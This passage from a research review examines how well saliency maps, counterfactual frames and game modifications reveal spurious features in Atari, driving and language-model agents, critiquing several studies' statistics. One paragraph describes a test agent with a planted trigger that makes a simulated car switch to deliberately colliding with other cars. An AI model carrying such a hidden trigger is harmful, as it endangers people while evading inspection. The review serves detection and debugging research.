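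The study had 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning. Half saw these generated frames. The other half saw real frames, called nearest-neighbour examples. For each original frame, the program searched 25 million recorded frames and picked the one most similar in the agent's internal representation that led to a different action.

Participants played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play one full game. They knew that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor, and they had to say which one it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then looked at ten examples from each agent and ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. After seeing a chart of their own ticks, they answered the same questions again.

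| Explanation | When asked | Picked the flawed agent | Picked the normal agent | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | Before | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Generated frames | After | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour examples | Before | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| Nearest-neighbour examples | After | 14 | 9 | 7 |

With the generated frames, correct identification rose from 57% to 90%. Nobody in this group named the exact flaw after watching the videos, but 60% did after seeing the explanations.

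Nearest-neighbour examples did not improve correct identification, which fell from 63% to 47%, though the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Olson and colleagues write in one place that these examples helped significantly, but their own table contradicts this. Only 17% of this group named the exact flaw, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing on both questions.

The retrieved frames often differed from the original in many ways. Some had extra aliens and others came from a restarted game. In one, the ship had moved, which hid the flaw that participants were looking for. The generated frames were rated less realistic, with an average of 4.0 out of 6 compared with 4.97 for real frames, but they differed less from the original. A small change seems to matter more than realism for finding a flaw.

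Olson and colleagues used a higher value for the setting that makes the generator change more of the frame when they explained the flawed agent, 100 instead of the 50 they used for most agents, so that its altered frames would look visibly different. An unmoved ship is easier to notice when more of the picture around it changes, so, as with saliency maps, it would have been fairer to explain both agents with the same settings.

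### Did the altered frames change the agent's action?

Two years later, in *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), including Olson, fed frames from the earlier method back into the same two agents. The normal agent took the requested action in 18% of cases and the flawed agent in 17%. The agents had six actions, so if the requests were spread evenly over them, the agents would take the requested action about 17% of the time even if the frames had nothing to do with it.

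This check may have been too strict. The agents normally receive four successive frames, but Huber and colleagues gave them the same altered frame four times, which removes all motion. Still, their own method reached 70% for the normal agent and 53% for the flawed one under the same conditions.

GANterfactual-RL treats the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It sorts frames by the action the agent takes in them and trains a network to convert a frame from one group to another and back. In its example frames, the ship moved for the normal agent but not for the flawed one. Huber and colleagues infer that their method is about as good as the older one at exposing this flaw, but they did not test it with participants on this pair of agents.

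Twenty-seven of 30 people found the flawed agent with the older method's frames, even though those frames rarely produced the requested action. Huber and colleagues suggest that the older method is good at leaving unchanged whatever the agent ignores, even when it fails to change the action. Participants only had to notice which object never changed.

That is enough to find a feature that a policy fails to use, but probably not to find one that it uses and shouldn't. To show that a car relies on the lake, a method has to alter the lake so that the car's steering actually changes, and a success rate of 17% would be a serious problem for that.

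### Understanding an agent and predicting its score

The main user study in *GANterfactual-RL* used three Pac-Man agents with different rewards instead of a flawed agent and a normal one. One agent trained on the game's usual score, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts. Another earned reward only for eating power pills, and the third earned it for each step it survived. Participants saw five frames from each agent and picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They could earn one point per agent.

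The average score out of three was 0.80 with no explanation, 1.18 with the older method's altered frames and 1.65 with the new method's. Scores with the new method were significantly higher than those with no explanation (p = 0.001) and those with the older method (p = 0.038).

These gains may be somewhat inflated. Each group started with 30 people, and Huber and colleagues excluded anyone who never looked at the altered frames, gave nonsensical answers or finished suspiciously fast. This left all 30 in the group without explanations but only 23 in the group with the new method. Those 23 may have been more careful than average.

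Understanding the agents better didn't help participants choose between them. The groups did not differ significantly when they had to pick the agent that would score more or survive longer. The agent rewarded for staying alive survived for about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the agent with the usual reward survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. Someone who understands perfectly what each agent is trying to do will still pick the wrong one for score if they assume that surviving longer means scoring more.

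Likewise, an explanation of a failing policy may correctly show that the policy responds to the lake, but we need knowledge of the task or a separate measurement to work out how much this hurts its driving.

An earlier Pac-Man study found even less benefit from saliency maps. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people short video summaries of three agents with different rewards. One group saw random moments of play, and the other saw moments that an extended version of HIGHLIGHTS had selected as important. Half of each group also saw saliency maps over the video.

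Participants again identified the objects that mattered to each agent. Without saliency maps, their average score was 1.5 for random moments and 2.5 for important ones (p = 0.008). Adding the maps raised the score for important moments only to 2.55 and lowered the score for random moments to 0.73.

Two more encouraging results were not quite significant. With maps, participants who saw important moments wrote better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), and those who saw random moments were better at picking the stronger agent (p = 0.062).

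Most participants didn't mention the maps when justifying their answers, and some found them hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent whose map was bright in many places was good because it seemed to be considering more information, when it actually hadn't yet learned what was important. Participants with training in AI compared agents better with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group. The maps also barely depended on which action they were supposed to explain, which may have made them less useful.

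This study's answer key may also be wrong. Huber and colleagues decided in advance which objects were correct, based mostly on each agent's reward. For the agent rewarded only for power pills, the correct objects were the power pills and Pac-Man. But they point out that an agent may pursue power pills without responding directly to them in the image, and their maps mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man. A participant who read the map correctly could therefore have lost points, which may partly explain the weak result for saliency maps. The hint-pixel test doesn't have this problem, because its designers controlled what information the agent could get from the cue.

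### Are comparisons harder to read?

The results so far concern the quality of the explanations, but people may find comparisons hard to use even when the explanations are correct. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, using explanations that matched the policy in at least 99% of sampled states.

The agent moved around a 20-by-20 maze. Participants had to predict its next move from a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. A complete explanation gave the agent's action at the end of every branch. In a contrastive explanation, some branches ended with an instruction to copy Alice, a player whose simple rule the participants had memorised. Alice moved up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stayed put if something blocked the way.

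Narayanan and colleagues varied the sizes of the complete and contrastive trees. People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when only the contrastive tree was large. They also found the complete tree easier when it was small, whatever the size of the contrastive tree. The contrastive tree was never significantly better, even when it had about half as many branches. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are comfortable with this sort of puzzle.

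Amitai and Amir's experiments, in which clips of disagreements helped people pick the stronger Frogger agent, seem to conflict with this result, but the tasks were different. Amitai and Amir's participants saw both agents act and had to choose between them, whereas Narayanan and colleagues' participants had to remember one policy to predict another. The extra work of remembering Alice's rule may explain the slower answers.

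It therefore seems best to show each policy's full map next to the difference map when comparing a failing car with a successful one. With only the difference map, readers have to work out what the successful policy was using.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues' tests come closest to a real investigation, although they used image classifiers rather than agents. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. The planted cue, which always appeared with one class, was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers then compared the explanations of spurious and normal classifiers on the same images, much as in a policy contrast.

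They measured the similarity between pairs of maps on a scale where 1 means identical. When the tag was in the image, the spurious classifiers' maps highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.

The normal classifiers' maps also highlighted the tag, even though these classifiers ignored it. Their similarity to the ideal map was 0.56 for the hand X-rays and 0.76 for the dog breeds, where the classifier that relied on the tag scored 0.71. A lake might likewise be bright in a driving policy's map just because it stands out in the image. An investigator who looked only at the failing policy's map could not tell whether this was the case, which is a good argument for including a reference policy.

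The maps did worse in two other situations. None of the techniques reliably revealed that a classifier relied on the blurred background, probably because a blur is not an object that a map can highlight. The colour of the bricks in Breakout is a similar case.

The other difficult situation was images without the cue, which an investigator is likely to look at if nobody suspects the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no useful warning there, but their numbers are less clear. For hand X-rays without the tag, the gradient maps of spurious and normal classifiers had a similarity of only 0.37, which counts as weak on their scale. The maps differed, but without a seed baseline we can't tell whether the tag was the reason.

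They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some knew that the classifier might be relying on a spurious cue.

People who saw only the predictions of a spurious classifier gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, whether or not they knew about possible cues, so the maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Only people who knew about the possible cues and used a technique called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it is useful only for testing cues the user already suspects.

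Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the explanations do contain the missing information. For each of three cues, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal classifiers on simple computer-generated shapes, from different starting weights. They then trained another network to tell from a single explanation whether a spurious or a normal classifier had produced it, and tested it on explanations from new classifiers, where guessing would be right half the time.

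With saliency maps, the network was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. People could see nothing unusual in these maps. Because there were many classifiers of each kind, chance differences between training runs can't explain the result.

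But the network was trained on 140 labelled classifiers, half of which had exactly the flaw it was looking for. Someone with one suspicious agent has no such set, and could train one only for a cue they already suspected. Cardozo and colleagues are right that the information is there, but people can't extract it, as Adebayo and colleagues say.

Someone investigating a failing agent has some advantages over the participants in these studies. Watching where the agent fails narrows the search, because frames from those places probably contain whatever is misleading it. This is another reason to take frames from around the decisive mistake, since frames from the training scenes may not show the lake.

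### What a harder test would include

None of these studies compares a failing agent with a successful one. In the hint-pixel and hidden-ship tests, both agents played well, so participants couldn't identify the flawed one from its play. This made the tests fair, but it also removed the main difficulty, which is that when one agent plays badly, the planted flaw may be only one of many differences between the maps.

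The participants were also told more than someone comparing agents in practice would know. Olson and colleagues told theirs that one agent had a malfunction and gave them four objects to choose from. Greydanus and colleagues asked which agent was more robust, which suggests that one was. In practice, both agents might rely on something spurious, or neither might.

A more recent test does use an agent that misbehaves. In a user study from *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a simulated car drives normally until a trigger occurs, such as being in a particular lane above another car, and then switches to a policy that tries to collide with other cars. Participants had to find the trigger, but they knew there was one and chose it from a list of four. The flaw was also a switch between two separate policies, not something one policy had learned in training. *Spurious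 Tool Use* comes closer to a natural flaw in this respect, because its language-model agents learned to respond to irrelevant tags that appeared with particular training questions.

None of the studies of agents asked people to judge two sound agents, so we don't know how often people would find a flaw that isn't there. This matters a lot if flaws are rare. Suppose an investigator examines 100 pairs of agents, and a spurious feature caused the failure in 10 of them. If the method finds 90% of the real cases but also raises a false alarm in 20% of the others, it will flag 9 real cases and 18 false ones, so two thirds of the flagged cases will be wrong.

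A better test would start with several driving agents trained on roads where a lake always appeared before a left-hand bend, and several others trained with the lake in random places. Agents that rely on the lake should fail on new roads where it no longer predicts the bend. The researchers could confirm which agents rely on it by moving the lake while keeping the road the same. They could then add agents that fail for other reasons, such as too little training, and pairs in which both agents are sound. Investigators would receive the pairs without knowing which flaw, if any, the researchers had planted, and would have to name the feature responsible or say that they found none.

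## Changing the suspected feature to test whether the policy relies on it

Moving the lake while keeping the road the same is also a good test when nobody planted the agent's flaws. If the car steers differently, the policy relies on the lake. If the car also gets round the bend more often, the lake contributed to the failure. The investigator should decide in advance which result would count against the suspicion, because a vague suspicion fits almost any result.

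In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen recommend putting every claim drawn from a saliency map into the same form:

{concepts} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

For the stuck car, the concept is the lake, the representation might be that water ahead means stop, and the behaviour is getting stuck at bends beside a lake. If this explanation is right, replacing the lake with grass should make the car take the bend more often, and adding a lake beside a bend that the car normally takes should make it get stuck there. If neither happens, the explanation is wrong. If only the first happens, the lake probably matters only in combination with something else at that bend. The vaguer claim that the background distracts the car doesn't lead to such specific predictions.

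Researchers have rarely tested such claims. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims between them. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation. Only three of the claims had further evidence.

For two of those three, Annasamy and Sycara modified the games. They placed an extra pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had taken in training, and the agent did not eat it. They also turned a triangle of aliens upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. For the third, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched it play and found that it usually died of suffocation.

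Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could show this to be false. The claim could be rewritten as a prediction, for instance that the agent will stop shooting at divers if they no longer share an enemy's colour.

### What exactly does the change alter?

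Atrey and colleagues group interventions by whether they change only the pixels, the pixels and the game's underlying state, or both of these and the concepts the claim is about.

| Intervention | What it alters | Atrey and colleagues' example | With the stuck car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Pixels only | Adding noise to an image to fool a network | Blurring the lake in the camera image |
| Semantics-preserving | Pixels and game state, but not the relevant concepts | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry | Rebuilding the map with grass in place of the lake |
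| Fat-hand | Pixels, game state and the relevant concepts | Teleporting the agent to a new position | Moving the car to a different bend with no lake |

Most saliency techniques distort the image, so the policy may be reacting to the distortion rather than to the change in the suspected feature. A fat-hand intervention can produce a normal image, but it changes other things along with the feature. For example, if the suspected feature is a lake and the car succeeds on a different bend without one, that bend may have been easier.

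Whether a change preserves the relevant concepts depends on the task. Mirroring the screen in Breakout leaves the game essentially the same, but mirroring a Duckietown road puts the car in the wrong lane. Even replacing the lake with grass could be a fat-hand intervention if the grass made the white edge line easier to pick out.

### Three claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They trained agents with A2C and computed gradient maps, blur maps and object maps, which are made by hiding one whole object at a time.

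In Breakout, a player can dig a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball along the top. Saliency maps often highlight this tunnel, and Atrey and colleagues first tested the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted all the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The saliency pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle. The tunnel's salience therefore depended largely on its position on the screen.

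This shows that the agent doesn't respond to all tunnels the same way. But the experiment measured the map rather than where the ball went, and the agent may still aim at tunnels in the place where it usually digs them. Counting how often the ball enters a moved tunnel would test that directly.

In Amidar, the score display was often as bright as the player's character, and the suggested explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The display has no effect on the game, so changing it should not affect a policy that ignores it. Atrey and colleagues changed it in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number just as often, fixing it for the whole game, and making it count down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

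The agent collected less reward under these changes, usually because it died early. The policy therefore relied on the display, as the maps suggested. The size of the loss varied, but the display's saliency stayed almost the same, so the maps did not indicate how much each change would reduce the reward. This is probably because hiding the display disturbs the network about equally whatever number it shows, while the number itself may lead to a harmless move or a fatal one.

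They correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps and from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps, and were just under 0.3 for gradient maps. The paper's text says that only one of the object-map correlations was significant, but its table shows p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values seem to treat 1,000 successive steps of play as independent, which they aren't, so the size of the correlations is a better guide. Even a correlation of 0.27 means saliency accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reward.

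The third claim, that Amidar agents avoid enemies by identifying those nearby, was based on enemies seeming brighter when they were close. In blur maps from 1,000 frames of ordinary play, all five enemies did tend to be brighter when closer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant correlation, of −0.13. Something else about the moments when enemies are close, such as where the player tends to be, may have made them brighter.

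Two of these three tests check only whether the map changes as expected, which is useful for judging the map but doesn't show what the policy relies on.

### Comparing the effect on two policies

Suppose that replacing the lake with grass raises the failing car's success rate from 40% of episodes to 80%. The lake may have been misleading the policy, but the new map may also be easier for any car. Making the same change for the reference policy helps to separate these explanations. Here are some invented results:

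| Policy | With the lake | Without the lake | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing policy | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Reference policy | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Gap between them | 50 points | 8 points | −42 points |

Removing the lake closes 42 of the 50 points between the policies. We can write this as a double difference, where F and R are the success rates of the failing and reference policies:

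(F<sub>without</sub> − F<sub>with</sub>) − (R<sub>without</sub> − R<sub>with</sub>) = (80 − 40) − (88 − 90) = 42.

The 42 points measure the effect of the failing policy's reliance on the lake only if everything else about the change affects both policies equally. Here, that means the failing policy would also have lost 2 points if it had ignored the lake. This assumption fails if, for example, the new grass hides part of the edge line and only the reference policy uses that line, or if one policy is more sensitive to unfamiliar scenery in general. Replacing another object of similar size, such as a house, is a useful check. If that raises the failing policy's success rate to 75%, the improvement is not specific to the lake.

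The double difference in percentage points can also mislead if the reference policy has little room to improve. Suppose the reference policy's success rate had risen from 90% to 98%. Its odds of success would have risen 5.4-fold (from 9 to 49), close to the failing policy's sixfold rise (from 0.67 to 4), which would suggest that the new map was easier for both. Yet the double difference would still be 32 points, which looks like strong evidence that the failing policy relies on the lake. Researchers can guard against this by computing the double difference in odds as well as in percentage points, or by choosing a bend hard enough that the reference policy fails fairly often.

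Some of the 42 points could also be due to chance. With 50 episodes for each of the four success rates, the 95% margin of error is about 21 points, and with 200 it is about 11. Starting both policies from the same positions should reduce it further. These margins apply only to this pair of policies, so a claim about the training method requires testing several policies of each kind.

The remaining 8 points need another explanation, such as the failing policy's weaker use of the edge line. The 42-point figure applies to bends like the ones in the test. On a map with few lakes, the same reliance would hurt the policy's performance much less.

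### Searching for features to change

The methods so far test a feature the investigator already suspects. Two others search through possible changes automatically, but they work only when the observation is a list of named features rather than an image.

One of these is ReCCoVER, by Gajcin and Dusparic, which looks for situations where a policy using different features would do better. It first picks out critical states, which the agent values at least as highly as any state it can reach in one step. These are often moments just before a large reward. ReCCoVER then sets one feature at a time to a new value and keeps only the altered states that the agent has almost never encountered (at most once in the recorded play, at the paper's setting).

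To get policies to compare with the original, ReCCoVER also trains a single network to act on many different subsets of the features by hiding a random subset in each training episode. From each altered state, the original policy and the policy for each subset run for a few steps. If the original fails and one of the others does much better, ReCCoVER flags the state and suggests using that policy's features there. If they all fail, the alteration probably made the task impossible.

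Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on two planted flaws. In a taxi game, they added a description of the passenger that usually indicated the destination, and trained an agent that relied on the description and ignored the destination. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged four of them, the drop-offs at the four possible destinations. It correctly did not flag the pick-ups, since an agent can pick up a passenger without knowing where they are going. After the agent was retrained with the suggested features, ReCCoVER flagged none.

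In a traffic game, the flawed agent copied the vehicle in front and ignored the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged one of two critical states, in which the light was red but the vehicle in front kept driving. That vehicle is a spurious feature at a red light, but the agent needs to watch it elsewhere to avoid hitting it, so hiding the feature throughout the game would have been a mistake.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were small and fairly easy. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the taxi's five features have 32 subsets and the traffic game's six have 64. Gajcin and Dusparic used only four subsets for the taxi and three for the traffic game. They chose these by hand and included the correct subset each time. They also worked out by hand which states should use the new features, and they describe the work as exploratory.

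The other method, *STACHE*, finds which changes to a state leave the policy's action the same. It starts from one state and changes one feature by one step at a time, such as moving the taxi by one square or giving the passenger a different destination, and continues as long as the action stays the same. The states it reaches this way form the robustness region, and the nearest states where the action differs are the minimal counterfactuals. The result is exact because the method checks the policy's action in every state it visits.

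In one of its examples, the taxi is at the passenger's location and the fully trained policy picks the passenger up. The robustness region has three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changes the action, as it should. When the taxi is still on its way to the passenger, the fully trained policy drives south in a region of 125 states, whereas the half-trained policy's region contains only the starting state. A larger region is not always better, because a good policy should be sensitive to the passenger's location when picking up and much less so when it only needs to keep driving south.

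An investigator could compute each policy's region from the same state and look for a feature that can vary freely within the reference policy's region but changes the failing policy's action. If the passenger's description were such a feature, the failing policy would rely on it by definition. But *STACHE* doesn't measure return, and many changes of action are harmless, so it can't show that this reliance causes the failure. ReCCoVER does measure return, so the two methods complement each other. The search in *STACHE* also takes longer as the region grows, and its examples use only small grids.

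### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest natural case of a spurious feature in a familiar game comes from Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. It took several years to confirm. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the ball was approaching, the agent's saliency map highlighted little besides its own paddle. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent had overfit to this opponent, but Atrey and colleagues list that claim among those nobody had tested by experiment.

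*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) came closer to the problem by training agents against two kinds of opponent. Agents often won with the full 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training against an opponent that always followed the ball. Against an opponent that followed the ball only when the ball was coming towards its paddle, the agent never got above 15 points in 10,000 rounds. This is surprising because an opponent that sometimes stands still should be no harder to beat. The paper suggests that agents use a paddle that always follows the ball as an extra sign of where the ball is.

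*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents, called SCoBots, that receive a list of the objects on the screen and choose actions with a decision tree that people can read. The tree for Pong used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

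They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as usual. Both the SCoBots and ordinary image-based agents dropped to the level of random play. The image-based agents' maps had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as we would expect from an agent that plays properly, since a good player might watch the opponent to decide where to aim. A policy contrast with a sound agent could have missed the problem for the same reason.

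Hiding a paddle produces a picture that the agents had never encountered in training, so it could have disrupted them for other reasons. A second test avoids most of this problem by leaving the paddle visible but keeping it still while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on six kinds of agent. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21:

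| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |

Five of the six policies went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA barely changed, so the altered game was still playable. PPO's score fell by 33 points and IMPALA's by 3, so the double difference is 30 points if we treat IMPALA as the reference policy for PPO. IMPALA has a different algorithm and network and was a weaker player to begin with, so we can't tell from this comparison why it coped better.

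Together, the decision tree and the two altered games are strong evidence that these agents rely on the opponent's paddle. However, the tree describes only the SCoBots, and the evidence for the image-based agents is a drop in score. A more direct test would move the opponent's paddle up or down in single frames, leave the ball where it is, and check whether the agent's paddle follows.

### Making Atari games easier

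The Pong test is one of more than 220 altered games in HackAtari. Blüml and colleagues made the alterations by overwriting values in a game's memory as it runs. Most changes are meant to make a game easier, or at least no harder, so that greater difficulty can't explain a lower score. The researchers tested agents on 17 games and found that every kind of agent did significantly worse overall on the altered versions.

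About 130 people tested whether the changes simplified the games. Each person learned one of 15 games, played it for 15 minutes, and then played an altered version. Scores rose clearly in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based agents, lost more than half its score in the altered versions of 10 of the 15 games.

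They measured the change in score relative to an agent that presses buttons at random:

change = [(A′ − Z′) − (A − Z)] / |A − Z|.

A is the agent's score, Z is the random agent's score, and the dashes mark the altered game. The part in square brackets is a double difference with the random agent as the reference. This corrects for the change making points easier or harder for any player to score. But a random agent's scores are weak evidence of how the change affects a competent player, so the human results are an important addition.

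Some of the results suggest that the policy relies on a specific feature. Recolouring the player's character in Boxing reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1, and recolouring the paddle and ball in Breakout reduced it from 391 to 4. When all the bricks were turned red, PPO's score rose slightly to 413. This agrees with the Breakout tests by Beylier and colleagues, where a change of brick colour hurt QR-DQN agents but not PPO agents. They repeated their tests after every million training steps, which is a good way to find out when an agent starts to rely on a feature.

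Blüml and colleagues conclude more generally that the agents "consistently rely on shortcut learning". This seems too strong, because people's success at the altered games shows only that those games are not too hard. An agent may also fail because a change makes the game unfamiliar, and a drop in score doesn't show which feature it relied on.

In Freeway, stopping all the cars lowered PPO's score from 31 to about 8 but raised IMPALA's from 33 to 35. When the cars stopped at the edge instead, PPO's score rose to 39 and IMPALA's fell to 11. Reliance on moving cars can't explain both results for either agent. The agents may instead get stuck in particular arrangements, for instance by waiting for a car that never moves.

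In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo must climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. Removing the monkeys and their coconuts cut the scores of all six agents from about 6,000–14,000 points to 81 or less. But as Delfosse and colleagues explain, punching monkeys scores more points than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. The monkeys are therefore highly relevant to the reward these agents learned to collect. Removing them also removes that source of points, which makes this a fat-hand intervention when used to test for a spurious feature.

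Blüml and colleagues point out that researchers may also start to train agents specifically for HackAtari's changes. A newer collection, *JAXtari* (2026), includes ready-made modifications for each game, such as different colours or rules, and one of its aims is to study shortcut learning. It is also designed for faster training, which helps because the strongest test of a suspected feature requires training new agents.

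### Retraining without the cue

If the lake caused the failure, a policy trained in the same way but unable to rely on the lake should not fail. Retraining avoids a weakness of the other tests, where an already trained policy may perform badly in an altered scene just because the scene is new. It also tests whether acting on the proposed explanation fixes the problem.

Researchers suggested this test long before they used it much. In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues claimed that a Breakout agent had overfit to the score display, and they suggested training an agent that can't see the display. Atrey and colleagues include this claim in their survey. Song and colleagues later trained with the scoreboard hidden in Sonic, which helped only a little.

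Delfosse and colleagues repaired their Pong agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agents scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent, which shows that an agent can learn to play well from the ball and its own paddle alone. The new agents also played well when the opponent was invisible, but this was guaranteed because hiding an object that isn't in the input doesn't change the input.

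Their other repair left the opponent in view and gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. They report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. This suggests that the original agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle because it was the easiest way to earn reward, and that a stronger incentive to follow the ball was enough to change this.

Because every training run involves chance, the investigator should also retrain several policies with the original set-up. If most of those also get round the bend, the first policy failed by chance. When the investigator retrains with the suspected feature changed, everything else about the training should stay the same. When Gajcin and Dusparic repaired their traffic agent, they hid the misleading feature at red lights and also let the vehicle in front run some red lights, so we can't tell which change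 fixed the problem.

Randomising a cue is usually better than removing it if the policy will encounter the cue later. A car trained without lakes may still react to one, whereas training with lakes in random places gives it the chance to learn that they don't matter, as random hint pixels did for the control agents. Partial randomisation may be enough, since weakening the correlation was largely sufficient in the tool-use experiments with language models.

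If the failure persists after retraining, either the cue wasn't the main cause or the new policy relies on a substitute, such as the clouds in Sonic. Retraining can also fix one weakness and leave another. Blüml and colleagues tested Boxing agents trained on binary masks, which show where objects are but not their colours. These agents scored 96 both in the normal game and with a recoloured player, a change that had reduced the ordinary PPO agents' score to −1. But when the two boxers swapped positions, the mask-trained agents scored −65, while the ordinary agents scored 57.

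## Applying the comparison to language-model agents and robot policies

The agents discussed so far received game screens, camera images or short lists of numbers. A language-model agent receives a prompt instead, and its actions include calls to tools such as a web search. Changing a single feature is much easier in a prompt, because deleting a tag leaves every other word as it was. Robots that follow instructions receive both a prompt and a camera image, so they can learn to infer their task from the image rather than from the prompt.

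### A tag that triggers web searches

*Spurious Tool Use* compares agents whose training differed only in one cue. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. In some runs, they added an irrelevant cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cue was either a line that looked like a reference to a web index, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. In the comparison runs, no question had a cue.

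They then gave each agent the same maths problems with and without the cue. If x is a problem and a is the cue, the effect of the cue is

Δ = π(search | x, a) − π(search | x),

where π(search) is how often the agent searches the web. Searching doesn't help with these problems, so a positive Δ means that the cue triggered needless searches. Some test problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that wasn't part of the training.

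| Cue | Test problems | Δ, trained without the cue | Δ, trained with the cue | Accuracy with / without the cue, trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | DeepMath | −0.3 | +19.9 | 53.4% / 54.0% |
| Web-index line | GSM8K | +1.4 | +39.2 | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | +1.0 | +7.7 | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | +1.4 | +20.1 | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | +1.5 | +21.7 | 48.8% / 57.4% |
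| Answer format | GSM8K | +1.8 | +9.5 | 81.6% / 93.4% |

For the agent trained with the cue, the web-index line raised the search rate on GSM8K from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The agent trained without the cue lost 2.4 points when the line appeared, although it hardly searched. Judging by accuracy alone, we would wrongly conclude that the agent trained without the cue was more sensitive to it.

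Accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training didn't penalise the extra searches. Investigators would miss most of these searches if they examined only failures, so they should compare the agents' intermediate actions as well as their scores.

The answer-format cue lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on GSM8K. But the search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so needless searches probably don't explain the whole loss. Training with this cue may also have changed how the agent writes its answers.

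Cues that suggest code, such as a notebook cell header, had no comparable effect. The researchers added them to the maths problems in training and then counted needless Python calls on factual questions. The largest increase was 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 points on the same questions for an agent trained without that cue.

The paper attributes this asymmetry to how well the agent learned to use each tool. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the maths problems. Swapping the cues supported this explanation. Search-like cues on the maths problems produced no shortcut, and code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A shortcut therefore seems to require a tool that the agent has learned to use well, and it is much stronger if the cue's wording suits that tool.

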